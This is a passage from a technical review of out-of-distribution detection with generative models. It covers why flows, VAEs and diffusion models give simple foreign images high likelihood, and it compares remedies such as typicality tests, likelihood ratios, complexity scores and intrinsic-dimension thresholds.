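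Suppose the prior variance in the two-weight example is 1, and the data reduce it to 0.01 along the familiar direction, in which both weights rise together. The variance stays at 1 in the opposite direction, in which one weight rises as the other falls. The weights then have a strong negative correlation, which independent Gaussians can't represent. If the exact posterior has covariance $\Sigma$, the best mean-field variance for weight $p$ is $1/(\Sigma^{-1})_{pp}$. When this variance is equal for all weights, it is also the same in every direction. The last column shows the results for 1,024 weights with the same exact posterior variances.

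| Direction | Exact variance | Mean-field, 2 weights | Mean-field, 1,024 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.91 |
| Unfamiliar | 1 | 0.020 | 0.91 |

With two weights, the approximation is twice as uncertain as it should be about familiar inputs, but its variance for unfamiliar inputs is about fifty times too small. With 1,024 weights, it learns almost nothing from the data.

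Odgers and colleagues prove that, with equal prior variances, the average mean-field variance over the training inputs is never below the exact one. Cooling can correct this, but no single temperature suits all inputs. In the two-weight case, the familiar direction needs $T \approx 0.5$ and the unfamiliar one needs $T \approx 50$. On several real regression datasets, the temperature that best matched the exact predictions was below 1 for familiar inputs and always higher for unfamiliar ones, often above 1.

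This gives a further reason for cold posteriors, though it can't explain the main results of Wenzel and colleagues, who sampled from the posterior without a mean-field approximation. The evidence for neural networks is also preliminary. Odgers and colleagues fitted a sine curve with two networks, and the one with 512 units per layer had wider intervals around the data than the one with 16. A variance of the wrong size makes a 90% interval inaccurate without necessarily ruining detection, because a detector only has to rank out-of-distribution inputs above familiar ones. In Glazunov and Zarras's tests, for example, Bayes by Backprop reached 99.6% on FashionMNIST against MNIST.

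## The view that density does not measure familiarity

A perfect model of photographs could still give images of house numbers a higher density than its training data. A very dense region can hold almost no probability if its volume is small enough. On this view, the models in the earlier experiments may have learned their data well, and the mistake is to assume that an input with high density resembles the training data. The remedies therefore mostly leave the trained model unchanged and compute a different score from it.

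### The typical set

The standard illustration is a Gaussian in many dimensions, such as 3,072 independent standard normal values, one for each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image. The density at distance $r$ from the centre is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$, so it is highest at the centre. But the volume of a thin shell at distance $r$ grows as $r^{3071}$, and the product $r^{3071}e^{-r^2/2}$ peaks at a radius of about 55. Nearly all samples lie within two or three units of that radius, and fewer than one in a trillion comes within 50 units of the centre.

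The log-density at the centre exceeds that of a typical sample by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 3{,}072 = 1{,}536$ natural-log units (2,216 bits), or about 0.72 bits per dimension. If the centre were a plain grey image, that image would have the highest density of all, yet the model would never generate anything resembling it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that the same thing happens in deep generative models. Their FashionMNIST model gave an all-black image the highest density of any input they tried, but they never saw the model generate one.

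The typical set contains the inputs whose $-\log p(x)$ is within some small $\epsilon$ of the model's entropy $H$, which is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the model's own samples. For the standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, this means $\tfrac{1}{2}\left|\,\|x\|^2 - d\,\right| \leq \epsilon$, which describes a thin shell of radius $\sqrt{d}$.

The typicality test follows directly. It rejects inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. For a batch of $M$ inputs, the score is

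$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H\right|$$

Nalisnick and colleagues repeatedly drew batches from held-out familiar images and set the threshold at a value that about 1% of those batches exceeded. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten. The test is much less useful for checking a single image.

The test fails when unfamiliar images have densities similar to those of the training data. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST assigned pictures of letters almost the same densities as clothing, and the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25. With the CIFAR-10 Glow, it flagged about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even when each batch held 150 images. The test did worse still with a Glow trained on celebrity faces. CIFAR images had an average density closer to that of the training faces than held-out faces did, so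 no threshold could have separated the two sets.

There is also reason to treat the Gaussian shell as a loose analogy. A flow's log-density is the log-density of its noise plus a volume term. If training images map to typical noise, an image that maps to the exact centre gains only 0.72 bits per dimension over them from the noise term. House-number images score more than one bit per dimension higher than CIFAR-10 images, so closeness to the centre can't explain the whole advantage. The volume term must supply at least the rest.

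Training images may not lie in the model's typical set. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, found that flows and diffusion models almost always gave their own samples a lower density than training images. This fits with the choice by Nalisnick and colleagues to estimate $H$ by averaging over training images, because averaging over the model's samples gave markedly worse detection. Their test therefore compares an input's density with the densities of training images, which is sensible but not quite the test that follows from the theory of typical sets.

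### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that whether an object is anomalous shouldn't depend on which of many equivalent numerical descriptions someone recorded, but its density does. As with the steps of a normalizing flow, an invertible change of description lowers the density wherever it spreads points apart and raises it wherever it squeezes them together. The argument applies even in one dimension and to a model with no errors.

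A hypothetical factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 metre, where the side length $s$ has density $2s$. One engineer records each cube's side length, another records the area of a face, and a third records the volume.

| Recorded quantity | Density | Cube with side 0.2 | Cube with side 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side, $s$ | $2s$ | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Face area, $s^2$ | $1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Volume, $s^3$ | $2/(3s)$ | 3.33 | 0.83 |

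Each engineer has a perfect model of the same cubes. Judged by density, the small cube is more unusual under the first engineer's model, the two cubes are equally unusual under the second's, and the large cube is more unusual under the last's.

The second engineer's situation can arise in any number of dimensions. Under weak conditions, passing each coordinate through its cumulative distribution function, conditional on the coordinates before it, makes the data uniform, so every input has density 1. The typicality test can't distinguish inputs either, because every log-density and the entropy are 0. Le Lan and Dinh also show how to change coordinates, altering only one dimension, so that the densities follow any chosen ranking.

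This argument shows that a density-based detector can't be guaranteed to work, though one could still be useful. Nobody records images in coordinates designed to defeat a density threshold, and the argument gives no reason to expect house numbers in particular to score highly in ordinary pixels. It does show that any density-based detector that works does so partly because of the representation. Le Lan and Dinh want researchers to state their assumptions about the representation openly. A ratio of two densities avoids the problem because a change of coordinates divides both by the same factor.

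### Why simple data get high density

The direction of the effect needs its own explanation, since simple images outscore complex ones and rarely the reverse. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from a standard identity. If $Q$ is the distribution of the foreign data and $p_\theta$ is the model's density, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - H(Q)$$

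A detector should respond to the KL term, which measures how badly the model fits the foreign data. The entropy $H(Q)$ measures how varied the foreign data are and does not depend on the model. The same identity holds for the familiar data $P$, so the model gives foreign data a higher average log-likelihood whenever the sum of the two terms is smaller for $Q$ than for $P$.

If a model fits familiar data perfectly and those data have an entropy of 100 bits, their average log-density is −100 bits. Foreign data with an entropy of 60 bits and a KL divergence of 25 bits from the model have a higher average, −85 bits, even though the model fits them worse. These averages don't show how often a foreign input has a higher density than a familiar one, but Chebyshev's inequality gives a lower bound. If the log-density of a random foreign input minus that of a random familiar one has mean $\mu > 0$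 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the foreign input has the higher density with probability at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$. With a mean of 15 bits and a standard deviation of 3 bits, that probability is at least 96%.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge a gap in this account. If the distributions of animal photographs and house-number photographs don't overlap, a perfect model of the animal photographs would assign house numbers zero density, and the KL term would be infinite. Real models don't behave this way, so estimation error must play some part, and other researchers consider it the main cause.

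*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* tests the entropy account by adding random noise to images of house numbers, which raises their entropy. With Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on celebrity faces, the AUROC rose from very low values to nearly 100% once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01, or two to three steps on the 0–255 scale. The entropy account predicts this rise, but the noise also changes how well the model fits the images, so the experiment doesn't isolate entropy.

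The same work builds a detector from this idea. The detector measures how similar an input is to the training images, using features from a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, adds more noise to less similar inputs, and then computes the density. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, its AUROC was 99.2%. The AUROC was 99.4% when the flow received only the noise, without the image, and 99.5% when the similarity alone was the score, so the pretrained features accounted for nearly all of the performance. In an artificial test with a weak similarity signal, adding density raised the AUROC from about 76% to 82%, but that test used a model trained on house numbers, for which plain density already works well.

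### Likelihood ratios

Dividing by a second density removes the entropy term. For a reference model with density $r$ and distribution $R$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta(x) - \log r(x)] = D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,R) - D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)$$

The reference model needs to share the main model's liking for simple inputs without sharing its knowledge of the training data. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train it on randomly altered copies of the training data. Their reasoning is that an input combines a background $x_B$, such as the black area around a digit, with a foreground $x_F$ that carries the meaning. Random alterations damage the foreground more than the background. If the two parts are independent and both models learn the background equally well, it cancels:

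$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} = \log p_\theta(x_F) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_F)$$

where $p_{\theta_0}$ is the background model. Say a foreign image gets a log-density of −20 for its background from both models, and −80 from the main model and −70 from the background model for its foreground. A familiar image gets −60 for its background, and −60 and −90 for its foreground. Plain density prefers the foreign image, at −100 against −120. The ratio prefers the familiar one, at +30 against −10.

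Ren and colleagues reported that their likelihood ratio significantly improved detection on images and genomic sequences, but later tests show that it depends heavily on the background model. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* reports an AUROC of 85.1%, while Kamkari and colleagues got 29.9% with a different flow. The ratio can also fail where density alone works. For a flow trained on MNIST and tested on FashionMNIST, the AUROC was 97.9% with density alone and 8.7% with the ratio.

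The formula for the average ratio shows how this can happen. Suppose the main model is perfect and the background model has a divergence of 30 from the familiar data, so the ratio averages +30 on familiar inputs. Foreign inputs have a divergence of 25 from the main model. If the background model fits them fairly well, with a divergence of 20, their ratio averages −5 and the method works. If it fits them badly, with a divergence of 70, their ratio averages +45 and they look more familiar than the training data. A background model trained on altered digits is unlikely to fit pictures of clothing well. One could instead train the background model on millions of unrelated images, but that requires outside data.

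### Subtracting the compressed length

A file compressor can take the place of the reference model. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, showed that density closely follows the simplicity of an image. When they averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single flat colour, the density rose at every step. Across a dozen datasets, the log-density from models trained on CIFAR-10 had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with the size of the compressed image.

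Their score subtracts that size:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

where $L(x)$ is the compressed length, with both terms in bits per dimension. A higher score means a more foreign input. If a familiar photograph costs 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 5.0 under the compressor, its score is −1.5. A house number that costs 2.4 and 3.2 scores −0.8, so it now looks more foreign despite its higher density. The score is also a likelihood ratio, because a compressor that uses $L$ bits in total for an input implicitly gives it a probability of $2^{-L}$.

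For a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the score raised the AUROC from 8.3% to 95.0% on house numbers and from 2.4% to 100% on flat colours. The AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose from 58.2% to 73.6%, but this improvement is less impressive than it looks. Serrà and colleagues compared images from other datasets with the training images, and CIFAR-10's own test images got 61.8% in the same comparison, when the ideal is 50%. With PixelCNN++, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 was only 53.5%.

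Because the score corrects for simplicity, it can penalize the familiar data when those are the simpler images. Kamkari and colleagues found that it lowered the AUROC from 98.7% to 77.1% for a flow trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10. The results also vary enormously between models. For models trained on celebrity faces and tested on house numbers, *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) reports an AUROC of 7.7% with a recent kind of flow, whereas *SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) lists 97.2% with a diffusion model. The subtraction works only when the number of bits a compressor uses for an image and the number a model uses rise at roughly the same rate, which is not guaranteed.

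### High density in a thin region

Kamkari and colleagues explain how a model can give foreign images a high density and still never generate them. Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The familiar component is wide in two directions, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and thin in the third, with standard deviation $\varepsilon$. The foreign component is wide in one direction and thin in two, and it has a tiny weight $\delta$. The peak density of each component is its weight divided by the product of its three widths, up to a shared constant, which gives

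$$\frac{\text{density at the foreign centre}}{\text{density at the familiar centre}} \approx \frac{\delta/(\sigma\varepsilon^2)}{1/(\sigma^2\varepsilon)} = \frac{\delta\sigma}{\varepsilon}$$

The foreign centre is therefore denser whenever $\varepsilon < \sigma\delta$. Suppose the foreign weight is one in a million, the large width is 1 and the small width is $10^{-7}$. The foreign centre is then $10^{-6}/10^{-7} = 10$ times denser than the familiar one, because the foreign component's probability is concentrated in a ten-millionth of the volume. Yet only one sample in a million comes from anywhere near it.

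The width doesn't need to be this extreme for images. If the foreign component is thin in $k$ extra directions, the ratio becomes $\delta(\sigma/\varepsilon)^k$. With $k = 100$ and $\varepsilon = \sigma/2$, $(\sigma/\varepsilon)^k$ is about $10^{30}$. A component with a weight of $10^{-20}$ would then be ten billion times denser than the familiar data, even though in practice nobody would ever see a sample from it.

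The local intrinsic dimension (LID) of an input is the number of directions in which the distribution around it is wide. A point on a circle drawn on paper has an LID of 1 because one can move only along the circle. House numbers vary in fewer ways than photographs of animals, so their LID should be lower. This difference also explains why the paradox occurs only with simple foreign images. If complex foreign images had a high density, they would also occupy a large volume, and the model would generate them.

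To estimate the LID with a flow, Kamkari and colleagues compute how a small step in the noise changes the image and count the independent directions in which the change exceeds a threshold. With a diffusion model, they use the directions in which the network moves slightly noisy images to remove the noise. These directions point towards the surface on which the data lie, so they show which directions are thin. The researchers count the thin directions and subtract that number from the total number of directions to get the LID. They set the thresholds for both counts using only familiar data.

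Their detector then applies one threshold to density and another to LID, and accepts an input only if both are high. This indicates that the region around the input holds a meaningful amount of probability. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Trained on | Foreign images | Flow density | Likelihood ratio | Complexity score | Flow, two thresholds | Diffusion density | Diffusion, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
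| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 7.3 | 66.6 | 93.9 | 95.1 | 24.0 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.3 | 29.9 | 83.5 | 93.6 | 6.4 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 39.1 | 39.6 | 47.9 | 65.5 | 36.0 | 64.8 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.7 | 30.2 | 77.1 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 99.6 |

Unlike the ratio and the complexity score, the two-threshold test doesn't worsen detection where density already works. Scatter plots of the FashionMNIST flow also showed MNIST digits at higher density and lower LID than clothing, as predicted. This is the most convincing evidence for the view, because the LID comes from the same model whose density fails.

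The AUROC figures somewhat overstate how well the detector would work in practice, however. For each false-alarm rate, they use the best result from any pair of thresholds, and a user who hasn't seen the foreign images couldn't know which pair that is. The detector also still has trouble telling faces from CIFAR-10 images. The diffusion estimates of LID differ greatly from those of established methods, but Kamkari and colleagues think their detector works anyway because only the ranking matters. The geometry shows that a dense, thin region can exist, but it doesn't explain why a model trained on animals and vehicles would put one where the house numbers are. Kamkari and colleagues explain that with other researchers' finding that flows respond to local pixel patterns that most images share.

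### Newer scores for flows and diffusion models

Computing the LID of a flow requires the full matrix of derivatives, which Bomatter and colleagues consider too computationally demanding for modern flows. Recent methods use less computation to check whether an input is atypical.

SCOPED adapts typicality to diffusion models. These models learn the gradient of the log-density at each noise level, so Barkley and colleagues compare the squared length of that gradient with the curvature of the log-density:

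$$T(x) = \frac{\|\nabla \log p(x)\|^2}{-\mathrm{Tr}\left(\nabla^2 \log p(x)\right)}$$

The numerator and denominator of $T$ have the same average over samples from the distribution, so $T$ should be near 1 for typical inputs. For a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in each dimension, $T(x) = \|x\|^2/(d\sigma^2)$. In 3,072 dimensions, this is 0 at the centre and almost always between 0.92 and 1.08 for samples. On real images, $T$ is less consistently near 1, so SCOPED learns which values are normal for familiar images at two noise levels and flags images with other values.

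SCOPED averaged 89.2% over nine pairs of datasets, using only two passes through the network and two derivative calculations that take similar compute. But it scored 47.7% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, slightly worse than guessing. Javid and colleagues later measured an average of 75.6% for SCOPED over twelve pairs, including several with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. In the same comparison, the typicality test averaged 70.1%, and the complexity score averaged 57.6% when applied to a diffusion model.

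Javid and colleagues use an example to explain why their detector, DUO, also measures the sensitivity of the network's internal features. In the example, familiar data lie on two parallel sheets and foreign data lie midway between them. Under heavy noise, the best denoiser can't determine which sheet an input came from, so it predicts a point near the middle. Foreign inputs are already there, so it reconstructs them better than familiar ones. But in the middle, a small shift towards either sheet changes the prediction a lot. They prove that in this example the denoiser is on average more sensitive to foreign inputs at every noise level.

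To measure sensitivity in a real network, DUO slightly perturbs the noisy image in 32 random directions and adds up the three largest components of the features' response. It averaged 89.7% over the twelve pairs, but only 54.4% on celebrity faces and 65.7% on CIFAR-10 when CIFAR-100 was the familiar data.

For flows, Bomatter and colleagues test the noise that the flow maps an image to. If the image is familiar, this noise should look like thousands of independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Density is a poor test of this because the density of Gaussian noise depends only on its length. A checkerboard of +1s and −1s with 3,072 entries has a length of exactly $\sqrt{3072}$, so it falls in the middle of the typical shell even though it is clearly not random noise.

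Their method, SITN, therefore runs two checks on each image's noise. The first uses the Anderson–Darling test to compare the noise values with a normal distribution. The second detects repeating patterns by splitting the noise into frequencies. In pure noise, the standard deviation of the power across frequencies equals its mean, but a pattern concentrates the power in a few frequencies and raises the ratio of standard deviation to mean above 1. The final score is whichever result is more unusual relative to familiar images. The table gives AUROC in per cent for single images.

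| Trained on | Foreign images | Density | Typicality | Complexity score | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 10.5 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 49.6 | 42.1 | 61.5 | 67.1 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 95.4 | 72.9 | 98.6 |
| Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 | 72.8 | 68.8 | 22.4 | 91.0 |
| Celebrity faces | SVHN | 17.9 | 65.6 | 7.7 | 98.6 |

The typicality test did worse than guessing on CIFAR-10 against faces. CIFAR-10 contains both very plain and very busy pictures, so its densities vary widely, and those of the faces fall in the middle. The images that the test ranked as most foreign were plain pictures from CIFAR-10. In the same experiments, the ensemble score WAIC reached only 33.2% with five of the newer flows, because the models' densities differed from one another about as much on familiar images as on foreign ones. Choi and colleagues had found that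 WAIC detected house numbers perfectly with Glow, but Nalisnick and colleagues had been unable to reproduce that result.

SITN still needs someone to decide which patterns count as suspicious. The checkerboard has the same density under the Gaussian as any random-looking noise of the same length, so it stands out only if someone has already chosen to look for regularity. The flow leaves large plain areas visible in the noise even for CIFAR-10 images, so the normality check sometimes wrongly flags familiar pictures with plain backgrounds.

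## The view that the density was learned wrongly

Nobody would expect a house number to appear in CIFAR-10, however many animal and vehicle photographs it contained. If house numbers never occur in the distribution behind CIFAR-10, their true density is zero, and a model that gives them a high density is wrong. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) defend this explanation against the idea that a perfect model would also give house numbers a high density. They argue that Bishop's rule of rejecting low-density inputs is sound, but that the models aren't accurate enough to use with it.

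### How a small error produces a high density

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that can occur under it. If familiar and foreign images have disjoint supports, a perfect model gives every foreign image a density of zero and so detects all of them. Le Lan and Dinh's argument doesn't apply in this case, because an image outside the support stays outside it under any change of coordinates.

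A model can be very wrong about house numbers and still generate convincing pictures. Zhang and colleagues show how small an error is enough to rank foreign images above familiar ones. Suppose the true distribution gives equal probability to each of a million familiar images and none to 100 foreign ones. A model moves one ten-thousandth of the total probability from the familiar images to the foreign ones and divides it equally among them. Each foreign image then has a probability of $10^{-6}$, and each familiar image has slightly less, $10^{-6} - 10^{-10}$, so every foreign image ranks above every familiar one. But only one sample in 10,000 is foreign, and the average negative log-probability of the familiar images rises from 13.8155 to 13.8156, which is too small a change to notice.

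The real gap is far larger than the one in the example. Glow gave images of house numbers about 3,300 bits more log-density than CIFAR-10 images. In a continuous version of the example, such a gap would require the foreign images to occupy a region more than $2^{3300}$ times smaller than the familiar ones. Because each image has 3,072 pixel values, this means only that each value has slightly less than half as much room to vary. Zhang and colleagues think a large difference in volume is plausible because many more combinations of pixels produce a textured picture than a smooth one. Kamkari and colleagues describe the same geometry with local intrinsic dimension. Zhang and colleagues add that the small, dense region exists in the model but not in the data.

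### Objections to the typical set

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the typical set is an arbitrary boundary. If each of 100 independent digits is 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, a typical sequence has about 75 ones. The sequence of 100 ones falls outside the typical set, although it is about 850 billion times more probable than any particular sequence with 75 ones. Replacing one of those sequences in the set with the all-ones sequence would keep the set the same size and slightly increase its total probability. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore don't justify treating the all-ones sequence as out-of-distribution.

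They also argue that if the supports do overlap, some foreign images would be indistinguishable from familiar ones, so no detector could be perfect. This objection has little force if the overlap is tiny. If CIFAR-10's distribution produced a house number once in $10^{20}$ pictures, a detector that rejected every house number would wrongly reject only one in $10^{20}$ familiar pictures.

If the supports overlap, a wrong model can also detect foreign images better than a perfect one. Zhang and colleagues treated a trained Glow model as the true distribution, drew 40,000 images from it and trained a second Glow on them for 50 epochs. The second model was less accurate, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45 for the first, but it separated celebrity faces from the first model's images with an AUROC of 98%, compared with 96% for the true density. Zhang and colleagues find this result implausible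 and count it against overlap. A defender of typicality could accept it, because the best score for overlapping distributions is a ratio of two densities, and there is no reason to expect one density to do as well.

### What no detector can guarantee

Even a detector that uses the exact density of the training distribution fails on some other distributions. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for practically any score, there is another distribution that the score can't distinguish from the training distribution better than guessing. This is because a score reduces each input to one number, so one can move probability among inputs with the same score without changing how the scores are distributed.

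Suppose familiar points follow a standard Gaussian in two dimensions. We draw foreign points from the same Gaussian, then move each one to the line $x_1 = x_2$, keeping its distance from the centre. The foreign points are easy to recognise on a plot because they all lie on that line. But the Gaussian's density depends only on distance from the centre, so the densities of foreign and familiar points have exactly the same distribution. The typicality test fails too, because it is computed from the density.

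Anyone who claims that one detector is better than another must therefore say which foreign data matter. Zhang and colleagues make such a choice when they assume that the familiar and foreign distributions have disjoint supports. For a perfect density, every blind spot of this kind lies inside the familiar distribution's support, so their assumption rules those cases out.

### Flows predict pixels from their neighbours

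A small error could put extra density anywhere, so it doesn't by itself explain why the extra density lands on house numbers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, attribute this to the architecture of flows. They first prove that the training objective does not determine the density at foreign images. Given any bounded density and any finite list of foreign images, one can construct another density that has the same value at every training image and is arbitrarily high at the foreign ones. Both densities get the same training score, so which one is learned depends on the solutions that the architecture and training method favour.

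Glow and RealNVP, an earlier flow, are built from coupling layers. Each layer splits the image into a part it leaves alone, $x_{id}$, and a part it changes:

$$y_{change} = \left(x_{change} + t(x_{id})\right) e^{s(x_{id})}$$

A neural network computes the shift $t$ and the scale $s$ from the unchanged part. The layer adds the sum of the values of $s$ to the log-density, so training favours large scales. But a large scale magnifies whatever remains after the shift, and the Gaussian noise distribution gives large values a low density. The best solution is for $-t$ to predict the hidden pixels closely, which leaves little to magnify.

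If the predictions typically miss by 0.1, the layer can multiply the remainder by 10 and still keep it near 1, which adds $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ to the log-density for each pixel. If they miss by only 0.01, the layer can multiply by 100 and add 4.6. In the usual checkerboard arrangement, every hidden pixel has visible neighbours. In a smooth image a pixel closely resembles its neighbours, so the layer can predict the hidden pixels accurately whether the image shows a shirt or a digit.

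Kirichenko and colleagues confirmed this by inspecting the layers. A RealNVP trained on clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well, and the scales were largest in plain backgrounds. The explanation also fits the experiment in which Lu and colleagues removed the house numbers' advantage by adding faint noise, because noise makes a pixel harder to predict from its neighbours but barely changes the overall variance.

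Even hiding an entire half of the image did not prevent the shortcut, because the layers learned to pass information to one another. The first layer encoded the top half of the picture in the bottom half, and the next layer decoded it. Later layers therefore reproduced half of a digit almost perfectly, although a network trained only on clothing could not have predicted that half from the other.

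Kirichenko and colleagues tried two changes to the layers:

- A "cycle mask" divides the image into quadrants and predicts each from the previous one, so that information about a quadrant must pass through several layers before it can help to predict that quadrant. With this mask, clothing had a higher average density than digits, but celebrity faces still had a slightly lower one than house numbers.
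- A bottleneck forces the network that computes $s$ and $t$ to compress its input to a few numbers, such as 10 or 50. This lowered the density of digits and left that of clothing unchanged. House numbers again kept a small advantage over faces.

These results are good evidence for the mechanism, since interfering with it weakens the paradox, but they are not a complete fix. The account covers only flows with coupling layers, though PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones, could exploit smoothness similarly.

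Kirichenko and colleagues also replaced the pixels with 1,792 features from EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet. A RealNVP trained on the features of celebrity faces separated the faces from house numbers with an AUROC of 99.99%, compared with 6.3% on pixels. For CIFAR-10 versus house numbers, the AUROC rose from 6.0% to 73.3%. There are a little over half as many features as pixel values, so the lower dimension alone is unlikely to explain improvements this large.

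### Correcting a VAE's likelihood

VAEs need different corrections because their likelihoods vary less between datasets. In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) found that the log-likelihood of house-number images was 1.40 bits per dimension higher than that of CIFAR-10 images under Glow, but only 0.49 higher under a VAE. Scores that rely on a large gap therefore tend to work less well for VAEs.

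Likelihood regret measures how much a VAE's lower bound improves when one fits the code to a single image. The decoder stays fixed. Starting from the encoder's mean and variance for the image, an optimizer adjusts them until the bound stops rising, and the regret is the improvement:

$$LR(x) = \max_{q}\, ELBO(x; q) - ELBO(x; q_{encoder})$$

A trained encoder should already be nearly optimal for images like those it was trained on, so optimizing it further for a single image should help more when that image is unfamiliar.

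Likelihood regret is less closely related to density than its name suggests. The bound falls short of $\log p(x)$ only by the encoder's error. Because $\log p(x)$ depends only on the decoder, it cancels when one bound is subtracted from the other, leaving the avoidable part of that error. Likelihood regret therefore avoids the faulty density but does not correct it.

Xiao and colleagues' likelihood regret raised the AUROC from 16.5% to 99.9% for clothing against digits, and from 16.1% to 87.6% for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, its AUROC was only 71% on celebrity faces and 69% on LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. The complexity score of Serrà and colleagues did slightly better on house numbers, at 91%, but fell to 3% on random noise, where likelihood regret reached 99%.

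In *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods*, Chauhan and colleagues (2022) found an error in the decoder that can be calculated exactly. They used a continuous Bernoulli decoder, which gives each pixel a distribution between 0 (black) and 1 (white). This distribution can peak sharply at either end but not in the middle. Even with a perfect reconstruction, a pixel of value 0.05 has a density of about 7.4, while a mid-grey pixel has a density of 1. For a small greyscale image of 784 pixels, the log-likelihood is therefore about 1,565 natural-log units higher if every pixel is 0.05 than if every pixel is mid-grey, solely because of the difference in brightness.

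The correction subtracts the log-density that the image would have if the VAE reconstructed it perfectly:

$$\log p_c(x) = \log p(x) - \log p(x \mid \text{perfect reconstruction})$$

For decoders without a usable formula, Chauhan and colleagues estimate the correction from the training images. They also stretch the contrast of every image to a standard range, which proved essential for colour photographs.

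Together, the two steps gave a perfect AUROC for clothing against digits. For a VAE trained on faces, they raised the AUROC from 47–79% to 85–88% on the foreign datasets other than noise. The method needs one pass through the network, which makes it 50 to 100 times faster than likelihood regret. It still did poorly when the VAE was trained on CIFAR-10. Chauhan and colleagues suggest this is because a VAE's likelihood depends on where things appear in the frame, and the objects in CIFAR-10 lack the consistent layouts of faces and traffic signs.

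### Tables and pretrained features

If flows fail because neighbouring pixels predict one another, they should do better on data without this spatial structure. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) applied Bishop's rule to 47 tables of measurements, using a simple flow trained on normal rows. The flow had the highest average AUROC of the 14 methods compared, 85.8%. It did worse than guessing (an AUROC below 50%) on only one table, the yeast data, where eight of the 13 other methods also did worse than guessing.

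Kim and colleagues count a failure as paradoxical only if most other detectors do better by a clear margin. None of the 47 tables showed the paradox by this definition. The definition is lenient because it excludes failures on tables that are hard for all detectors, but only one table had an AUROC below 50%, which suggests that severe failures are rare on these tables even without it.

They attribute the difference partly to weaker correlations and partly to lower dimension. They extend the entropy argument of Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem by proving that, when an almost perfect model assigns higher density to the foreign data on average, the possible size of this reversal grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. To test the effect of dimension, they reduced images to independent components. For CIFAR-100 against house numbers, the AUROC was 8.4% with 1,024 components and 34.9% with 30.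 Even 34.9% is much worse than guessing, so dimension explains only part of the failure.

The theorem, like the original entropy argument, applies only if the supports overlap, so it doesn't show that a perfect model would assign higher density to house numbers. The results on tables are what Kirichenko and colleagues would predict, but they don't rule out the typical-set account, because the gap between a distribution's densest point and its typical points is also small in low dimensions.

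Pretrained features provide a harder test. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, took features $z$ from DINOv3, a general-purpose image network, and scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance from the familiar data,

$$(z-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the familiar features. Up to a constant, this is $-2$ times the log-density of a Gaussian fitted to them, so flagging large distances is Bishop's rule applied to features.

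The AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from images of house numbers was at least 98% with all three network sizes, compared with 9.1% for a diffusion model's pixel likelihood. With the largest network, the AUROC was 97% against CIFAR-100, and 86.5% and 90.8% against two sets of out-of-distribution images chosen to resemble CIFAR-10.

Density works well when it is estimated on features instead of pixels, as Kirichenko and colleagues would expect. But a single Gaussian is a much cruder model than a flow, so its success can't come from estimating the density more accurately. The features were also learned from a large outside collection of images, which makes the comparison with a model trained only on CIFAR-10 somewhat unfair.

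### Showing the model foreign examples

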